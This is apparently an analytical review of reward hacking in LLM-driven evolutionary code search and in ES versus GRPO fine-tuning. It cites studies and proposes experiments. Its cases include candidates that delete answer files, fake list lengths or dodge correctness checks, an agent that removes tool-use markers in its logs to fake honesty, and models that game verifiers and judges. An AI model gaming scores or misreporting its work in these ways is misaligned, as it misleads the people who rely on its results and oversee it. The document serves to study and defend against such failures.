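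Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the single-transaction schedule. At that rate, an engineer has a 5% chance of getting it from one run and an 87% chance when keeping the best of 40. More runs also make the loophole easier to discover. Counting the scheduled transactions closes the loophole.

Sometimes a second measurement is enough to close an obvious loophole. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their score combined missed attacks with false alarms, so a probe couldn't get a perfect score by flagging every request, as it could have if only missed attacks counted. They report that AlphaEvolve found a probe that beat the baselines, with a bootstrap probability above 95%.

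### Faults in the evaluation code

In the cases above, the evaluation code worked as written. A candidate that is itself a program can also interfere with that code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. For a broken sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, many candidates suddenly received perfect scores although they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files that held the correct answers, and without them the scoring code gave every candidate full marks, so selection could no longer favor better candidates.

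AlphaEvolve's users see such exploits regularly. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments over three months. One reported that the system had created a new kind of list and "updated the meaning of length" for it. For example, if the score is the number of points in a valid arrangement and the evaluator uses the list's reported length, a custom list could report 1,000 while holding ten points. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but the function relies on an object that the candidate supplies. Copying the points into an ordinary list and counting them would prevent this.

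Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacking a frequent failure but do not report how often it occurred. Users often noticed it when a promising score turned out to come from cheating, then changed the evaluator and restarted. A separate AI agent also checks each experiment for known loopholes before it starts. It caught common ones, but new ones still appeared during the runs. The discrete-approximation loophole that Georgiev and colleagues found is harder to anticipate because the approximation looks harmless.

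In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, which evolved code for graphics chips and scored it by speed, provided the output was correct. Outside users reran some of the code and found that a supposedly much faster program was slower than the original. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit that let some programs avoid the correctness check, and it tightened the evaluation.

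The other system is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code. Its developers tried to evolve agents that would stop claiming to have run tools, such as software tests, when they had not. The score depended on markers in the agents' logs that showed real tool use. One agent removed the markers and got a perfect score, despite instructions not to change them. The developers caught this by reading the recorded changes.

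### A rate for five tasks

The scheduling exploit led Oved's group to check its other results. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), the group re-ran winning programs and tested whether they had done the whole task. All these programs came from OpenAI's gpt-5-mini:

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Winning programs affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
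| Sending data between cloud regions | A plan that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Sending data between cloud regions | A plan that misreported its own cost | 2 of 113 |
| Assigning requests to language-model servers | A system that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Two geometry problems | Nothing invalid | 0 of 240 |

The cost exploit worked because the scorer read prices from the network description the program submitted instead of the original. A plan could deliver all the data and still receive a falsely low cost, and only comparing the two descriptions revealed the exploit.

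Unlike the anecdotes, these are rates, but they describe five particular scorers. They also count only the best program in each run, so they leave out exploits that a run found and later surpassed. The two geometry problems had no exploits because their evaluators check the output independently.

### How one inflated score takes over

An exploit does little harm if the search discards the candidate that uses it, but selection favors candidates with inflated scores. In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates got the score it produced.

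*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a program-evolution system whose settings could let an exploit spread. Vesper keeps five populations, called islands, of at most five programs each, and draws 70% of parents from the top fifth by score. If each island is ranked separately, the top fifth of a full island is one program. If that program used an exploit to get an unbeatable score, it would be the parent of 70% of the island's new programs. Some of these would inherit the exploit and replace programs that don't use it in the other four places. After every 50 programs, Vesper also copies the top performers to neighbouring islands, which would spread the exploit there.

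An ES responds differently because it moves its weights only part of the way toward any one copy. Suppose 29 copies score about the same and one uses a hack to score ten billion. After normalisation, the hack has a Z of 5.4 and every other copy has about −0.19, so the real differences between the others disappear. The update points almost entirely toward the hack, but with the settings that Qiu and colleagues used for language models, it covers only about 9% of the distance. If the hack needs exact weights, the next 30 copies may all miss it. If it works over a wide region, some may land there again, and the search will keep moving toward it.

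Using ranks instead of raw scores limits how much one copy can influence the update. The evolution strategy that found the Q\*bert bug gives its best copy about 8% of the total weight, however large its lead. Several copies would have to exploit the bug in the same round to dominate the update.

### Vesper's second check

In Vesper, after the evaluator scores a program, a second AI agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper excludes programs flagged as exploits from the parent pool.

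Ishibashi and colleagues tested this on packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles cannot cover more area than the square has, so the sum can never exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. Without the second check, runs using OpenAI's gpt-5.2-codex reported scores above ten billion. The researchers therefore ignored every score above 3 when they compared results. All runs had the same budget of 40 million tokens, the chunks of text that language models read and write. In some runs, the agent writing the programs could also consult a database of earlier attempts:

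| Model | Database | Second check | Programs per run | Flagged | Best valid score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5.2-codex | no | yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | no | no | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | yes | yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | yes | no | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | no | yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | no | no | 110 | – | 2.63586 |
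| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | yes | yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | yes | no | 90 | – | 2.63598 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that the check improved results for the stronger model, but the table doesn't support this. The best valid score was the same in one comparison and lower with the check in the other three. Runs with the check also produced fewer programs. Each row covers only two runs, so the small differences may be chance. The runs without the check still reached a good packing despite the enormous false scores, perhaps because they found it before the hacks spread or on an island the hacks had not reached.

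The check still has some use, because simple geometry rules out a score of ten billion but not a false score of 2.64. The experiment would have tested the check better if the hacks had been plausible. It also reports no error rate for the second agent, which could have flagged legitimate programs or missed subtle hacks.

The difference between the two models looks more reliable. If the smaller model had hacked at the lower of the two rates, 7.8%, about eight of the 101 programs in each run would have been flagged. The second agent also used the smaller model, so it might have missed the kind of hack that model produces. But independently of that check, no score from the smaller model exceeded what a real packing can achieve. Two models and one task are too few to establish Ishibashi and colleagues' suggestion that hacking generally increases with ability.

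### New algorithms, retuning and overfitting

A rising score may come from a hack, a better algorithm, or better settings for an existing one. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoTrace to tell these causes apart. It records every program, prompt and score from 121 runs of four program-evolution systems, with five language models and 16 tasks.

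A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and its labels agreed well with a human's on a sample of 200. The most common type was retuning, such as changing a numerical constant. Changes to a program's structure were less common but more likely to raise the score. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier.

Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much retuning could achieve alone. They took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and adjusted only the constants, using a standard optimiser that tried 24 settings. For 13 of 15 programs, this matched or beat the best score of the whole evolutionary run. Much of the later search on these problems therefore did what a simpler method does with far fewer attempts. Retuning is not reward hacking, though, because a better packing is a real improvement however the search found it.

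Overfitting is closer to hacking. Ten of the tasks were programming contest problems, on which a program gets a public score during the search and a private score from tests not used in the search. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the contest problems checked. On one problem, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both improved their public scores, but OpenEvolve's private rating rose by 1,606 points while ShinkaEvolve's fell by 1,610.

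### Evolution against independent sampling

If selection contributes little to evolutionary search, a language model should do about as well by writing many programs from scratch. Wolpert and Macready's use of blind search as a minimum standard rests on the same idea, although the model's guesses are far from blind. Oved's group compared evolutionary search with independent sampling, using 8,000 independent programs per task.

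Earlier comparisons usually gave both sides the same number of programs. But each request in an evolutionary run includes the current program and some earlier ones, so it uses 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent program takes 4,000 to 6,000. With equal tokens, sampling gets about six times as many attempts. The table shows the best evolved score divided by the best sampled score under equal tokens, after the group removed exploits. Each range covers the three evolutionary systems:

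| Task | gpt-5-mini | A different model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heilbronn (placing points in a triangle) | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 |
| Sending data between cloud regions | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 |
| Assigning requests to servers | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 |

(The different model was Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first two tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest.)

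With gpt-5-mini, evolution was clearly better only on the Heilbronn problem, where improving a good program kept producing gains. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was also much better on the data-sending problem. So the value of selection depends on both the task and the model. The comparison somewhat favours sampling because it stops at 8,000 samples, when evolution was still improving. Pelleriti and colleagues cite work by Gideoni and others that also found simple baselines competitive with elaborate evolutionary systems.

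Exploits can make evolutionary search look far better than it is. AdaEvolve's advantage on transaction scheduling was 5.06 before the audit and fell to 1.02 when the group required every transaction to be scheduled.

### Faulty scores and landscape effects

Most of these cases can be explained without landscape theory. The empty list, the overflowing brake force and the one-transaction schedule all scored better than legitimate solutions, so any search that reaches such a candidate and keeps the best-scoring one will return it.

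The landscape affects whether a search reaches the exploit. Only one of three Q\*bert runs with the same game, score and settings found the bug. In the scheduling task, the score of 21,277 was 5.06 times that of the best independent samples, which implies that they scored about 4,200, slightly below a schedule evolved without the exploit. The exploit was therefore rare among programs written from scratch, but some evolutionary runs reached it. AdaEvolve found it early, so it probably did not get there by dropping transactions one at a time.

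The language model matters too, because it determines which programs are neighbours. The group found scheduling exploits in 3 of 120 winning programs from gpt-5-mini and in none of 118 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. That difference could easily be chance, but Vesper's two models differed much more. In both experiments, the scorer stayed the same and only the likely mutations changed.

None of the cases shows deception or a wide peak leading a search to a hack when an intended solution would have scored higher. The clearest local optimum, which was not a hack, comes from the submarine game Seaquest. Most of the ES runs by Chrabaszcz and colleagues ended with a policy that dived to the bottom and fired left and right until it ran out of oxygen. It scored well above a random policy, but far better play was possible. A perfect score function would not have helped, because the existing one already rewarded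 better play and the search could not find it.

Changing the score to help a stuck search can create a new loophole. One AlphaEvolve user wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible. The score gave credit only for complete solutions, so all incomplete solutions scored the same and the search had nothing to guide it. The team suggested partial credit for cutting most of the edges, with a large penalty for each one missed. The user had already warned that cutting 99% of the edges is very different from cutting all of them. If the penalty is too small, the new score rewards using fewer planes and leaving some edges uncut.

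## Whether evolution strategies exploit rewards less than reinforcement learning

The Q\*bert bug shows that an evolution strategy (ES) can find an exploit and build a policy around it. But Qiu and colleagues claim that ES hacks the reward less readily than reinforcement learning does in fine-tuning language models. If they are right, an engineer whose reward function is imperfect could reduce the risk of reward hacking just by changing the search method.

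### Why ES might hack less

The claim that evolution strategies (ES) exploit rewards less rests partly on where each method adds noise. GRPO samples each token from the model's probabilities. Suppose a meaningless symbol would earn a high reward, and the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing it at each position. A group of 30 answers with 200 tokens each has 6,000 positions, so the symbol has a 45% chance of appearing at least once. If it appears, GRPO makes it more likely. In the ES runs, the model always picks the most probable token, so the symbol appears only if the noise in the weights makes it the most probable token at some position.

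Averaging over the noisy copies should also reduce reward exploitation, because a policy that needs exact weights, such as the narrow dive, gets a low average score. Qiu and colleagues argue that a hacked solution usually has few good solutions near it.

They also suggest that the reward for a long answer is a jagged function of the weights. Adding noise to the weights smooths this function directly, while random token choices may not. They note that this explanation still lacks direct evidence.

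### The conciseness experiment

Qiu and colleagues tested the claim by training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. The reward was

R = −|len(y) − len(s)|

where y is the model's answer, s is the shortest correct answer, and len counts characters. Nothing in this formula checks whether the answer is right. If the question is 3 + 5, then "7" earns as much as "8".

The training set had only two questions. One was that sum, and the other was whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The answer key has "No" for the second question, although the premises imply "Yes". Answering "Yes" loses only one point, because it is one letter longer than "No". Each trained model then answered eight other short questions, such as what the capital of France is, 20 times each.

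KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. GRPO can penalize this movement, with a weight called β. Qiu and colleagues tried β = 0 and ten values from 0.01 to 1. They gave ES no penalty and tried three values of σ. They ran each setting four times, for 1,000 updates per run, and both methods sampled 30 answers per question at each update.

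With β at 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsensical symbols. ES never did. The table gives the settings with an average reward above 0.85, on a scale where 1 is a perfect length and 0 is 2,000 characters off:

| Method | Setting | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | in some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | in some runs |
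| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | none seen |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | none seen |
| ES | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | none seen |
| ES | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | none seen |

The averages exclude runs that hacked the reward, so the first two rows describe only the GRPO runs that did not. ES matched GRPO's reward while staying closer to the original model, and it had the practical advantage of not needing a tuned penalty. Qiu and colleagues also report that GRPO's rewards varied 15.5 times as much between runs, but this figure appears to compare GRPO's least consistent setting with the most consistent ES setting. Comparing GRPO's most consistent setting with the other ES setting gives a ratio of about five.

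### How much the experiment can support

Twelve ES runs without a hack are weak evidence that ES never hacks rewards. If ES hacked in 22% of runs, all twelve would still be free of hacks about 5% of the time.

The strength of the comparison with GRPO depends on how many of GRPO's eight runs with little or no penalty hacked the reward, and Qiu and colleagues write only that these runs "sometimes" did. If two of the eight hacked and the two methods were equally prone to hacking, both hacked runs would be GRPO runs by chance about 15% of the time. If four of the eight hacked, that probability would be 1.4%, which would be fairly convincing evidence of a difference.

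The experiment also had no separate score for correctness. Qiu and colleagues use KL divergence as a stand-in because they find that it correlates strongly with how well the model answers questions. But a model can hack often and still have a low KL divergence if the original model already hacked. Suppose the original hacks in 40% of its answers and training raises this to 80%. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is 0.33. Raising the rate from 1% to 50% gives a KL divergence of 1.61, even though the resulting model hacks less often than the one at 80%.

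ES may also have stopped well short of the maximum reward. A reward of 0.919 means the average answer missed the target length by about 162 characters, perhaps because a few answers were very long. Answering the question about France with three meaningless symbols would miss the target by two characters and score 0.999. So hacking could still have raised the reward when the ES runs stopped, and longer or more aggressive runs might have led to it.

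GRPO's own results also suggest that optimisation pressure contributes to hacking. At lower learning rates, its rewards stayed close to the original model's. It earned high rewards only with a high learning rate and a small penalty, settings that Qiu and colleagues note often break the model. Pressure can't fully explain the hacking, though, because ES earned similar rewards without any visible hacking. GRPO with β = 0.0167 did too, which suggests that a small penalty can provide much of the same protection.

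A hack could also occupy a wide region of weight space. Many different symbols would make a short nonsensical answer, so many different weights might produce one. Qiu and colleagues' averaging argument depends on how much noise can be added to the weights before this hack disappears, which they didn't measure.

Ba and colleagues report a finding about the weights that fits the argument about tokens. Of the 100 largest changes that each method made to Llama-3.2-3B, all of GRPO's were in the token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token as it enters the network. For ES, 72 were in normalisation weights, which rescale signals inside the network. GRPO may therefore be quicker to change how the model treats a single token, but the study did not test for reward hacking.

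The September 2025 version of the paper included the conciseness experiment. The February 2026 version adds tests on mathematics, Sudoku and the ARC-AGI visual puzzles. For its broad claim about hacking, however, it still cites only the conciseness experiment and the 2018 work on walking humanoids, which did not count hacks.

### Whether ES damages other abilities

Qiu and colleagues also expect ES to be less likely than RL to remove a model's ethical guardrails. They infer this from the conciseness result, which comes from eight short questions. Evidence on whether ES preserves other abilities is mixed.

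Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 Countdown puzzles with ES and with GRPO. During training, they also tested it on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. The ES model was close to its best Countdown score after about 200 updates, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that, to about 10% below its best value. The GRPO model's HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

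They blame the size and spread of the weight changes. After 500 updates, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. ES had also changed most of the weights, while GRPO had left about 95% of them almost unchanged.

Ba and colleagues object that one model, one training task, a small training set and one test can't distinguish general forgetting from overfitting. Abdi and colleagues acknowledge that a single test doesn't capture every kind of loss. When Ba and colleagues trained three models on GSM8K, they found no general collapse. Averaging their results over the five tasks not used in training gives these changes from the original model, in percentage points:

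| Model | Pass@1: ES | Pass@1: GRPO | Pass@32: ES | Pass@32: GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.5 | +2.3 | +2.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

ES did better than GRPO when a model had 32 attempts, but worse when it had one. HellaSwag allows one answer per question, so it is closer to the one-attempt measure, which favours GRPO. Even so, the largest loss for ES in this table is half a point, far less than the drop Abdi and colleagues saw.

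Overfitting to a small training set can't fully explain the forgetting, because GRPO trained on the same 200 puzzles and didn't forget. Another possible explanation is the random walk in the weights, since noise that is harmless for Countdown may still harm HellaSwag. That would explain why the damage continued after the learning had stopped, and it would be a reason to stop an ES run early. Ba and colleagues are also cautious about repeated training on new tasks, where ES might preserve some abilities and lose others.

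Forgetting differs from reward hacking, since losing HellaSwag accuracy doesn't raise the Countdown score. But an engineer who cares about guardrails has to worry about both, and neither can be detected from the reward.

Abdi and colleagues also found a different winner on the training tasks, with GRPO beating ES in seven of eight comparisons. The margin was usually about 4 points or less, but it was 22 points on Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B. Results for that model depend heavily on how GRPO is implemented, so a difference in reward hacking between one GRPO program and one ES program may not hold for others.

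### Selection without training

Best-of-n samples n answers from a model and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model's weights. It can still produce reward hacking, and its simplicity makes it a useful baseline for ES and GRPO.

The KL divergence between the selected answers and the original model's answers has a simple limit:

1. Give each possible answer a percentile u, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. A random answer is equally likely to have any percentile.
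2. The best of n answers falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the winner's percentile is therefore n × uⁿ⁻¹.
3. The KL divergence is the average of log(n × uⁿ⁻¹) over the winners. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is exact when no two answers tie. In general it is an upper bound, which Beirami and colleagues established in 2025. The last column shows how often a hack that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the original answers would appear among the n samples:

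| n | KL divergence at most | Chance that the hack appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% |
| 30 | 2.43 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | over 99.9% |

If the hack always scores highest, the last column also shows how often best-of-n returns it. Best-of-n can make a hack at most n times as common as in the original model. Training has no such limit, because each round samples from the model the previous round changed. If each round doubled the odds of the hack, the hack would make up about half of all answers after ten rounds.

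In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that optimising against a learned reward model, a network that predicts human ratings, kept raising the model's score, while a separate measure of quality first rose and then fell. Later work by Khalaf and colleagues found that with best-of-n, true quality can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the errors in the score. For example, a score that is ten points too high for every answer still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting on it does no harm.

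### An evolutionary search over text

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared reinforcement learning with an evolutionary method on 32 simulated sets of rules with known loopholes. The evolutionary method was EvoPrompt, in which a language model mutates and recombines a population of texts. All methods had the same number of attempts, and the figures are percentages:

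| Method | Known loopholes found by its first strategy | Known loopholes found in total | Strategies that matched a known loophole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-n | 33.8 | 53.8 | 84.3 |
| EvoPrompt | 43.4 | 53.4 | 78.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 44.4 | 61.3 | 90.9 |

Early on, EvoPrompt found almost as many loopholes as reinforcement learning, but it found fewer overall. By the end it had found no more than best-of-n, so its mutation and recombination mainly helped it find the first loopholes sooner.

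This result is weak evidence that evolutionary methods exploit rewards less, because EvoPrompt never changes the model's weights and so neither of Qiu and colleagues' arguments applies to it. A more likely explanation is that reinforcement learning could build what it learned into the weights, which ES can also do.

### Weights, selection and prompts

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) sets out a framework for comparisons of this kind. It distinguishes three things that optimisation can change: a model's weights, the selection among its answers, and the lasting text in its prompt. The paper relies on mathematics, a small numerical example and earlier results, and includes no new experiments on language models.

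In one of those earlier results, an automatic process rewrote the prompt for a model that looked for defects, and a second model judged the first model's explanations. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new prompt used vocabulary that the judge tended to accept. The first model's precision in identifying defects did not change. So a few words in a prompt can produce reward hacking without any training.

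The three methods can't be ranked by vulnerability using only how far each can move a model from its starting point. Wahi proves that this distance can limit the gap between the score and the true reward, but only under certain conditions, and gives a counterexample to ranking methods by distance alone. A method may move a model a long way in directions where the score is accurate, while a small move may be enough to reach a nearby hack.

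Wahi also separates the behaviour a method could produce from the behaviour a particular search will find, which is the most useful part of the framework for comparing ES with GRPO. Both can change every weight in the same model, so both could produce the same hacks. The disagreement is about which hacks each search finds and keeps, and that has to be tested by experiment.

### An experiment that could settle the question

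*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO to train a language model against a faulty verifier, a program that accepts or rejects answers. It measured acceptance and correctness separately, which is a good way to measure hacking. Over 20 rounds, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Hacks rose from 56.2% to 97.8% of accepted answers, and all five runs showed the same pattern. A second starting model, fine-tuned on a different mixture of examples, gave similar results.

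Running ES on the same task would be a good start. About 39% of the first model's answers were already hacks before GRPO began, so ES would not need to discover anything. If it still hacked less, the argument about rare tokens couldn't be the reason. A full test would go further:

1. Choose several tasks with a faulty score and an independent check of correctness. Include some hacks that the starting model almost never produces and some that it produces often.
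2. Train the same model with ES and GRPO, with several values of σ for ES and several penalties for GRPO. Use best-of-n as a baseline.
3. Record the score and correctness throughout, and compare the methods at equal scores instead of after equal numbers of updates. Otherwise a slow search will look honest.
4. Run each setting about 30 times and report every run, including those that hacked. Thirty clean runs would put the true rate of hacking below about 10%, with 95% confidence.
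5. Add noise to the weights of hacked and honest models, and measure how much each can take before its behaviour changes.

The competing explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| Hacks are too narrow to survive noise in the weights | Hacked models tolerate less noise than honest ones, and ES hacks more as σ shrinks |
| GRPO stumbles on rare tokens | ES hacks less only where the starting model rarely hacks |
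| GRPO optimises harder | At equal scores, both methods give equally many correct answers |

More than one of these could be true, and the answer could differ between tasks.

One part of the experiment needs no new training if the hacked GRPO models from the conciseness experiment still exist. Qiu and colleagues could make a few hundred copies of one of these models, add different random noise with σ = 0.001 to every weight in each copy, and count how many copies still answer with short nonsense. If nearly all of them do, the hack covered a wide enough region of weight space for ES to keep it, and something else must explain why it didn't appear in the ES runs.
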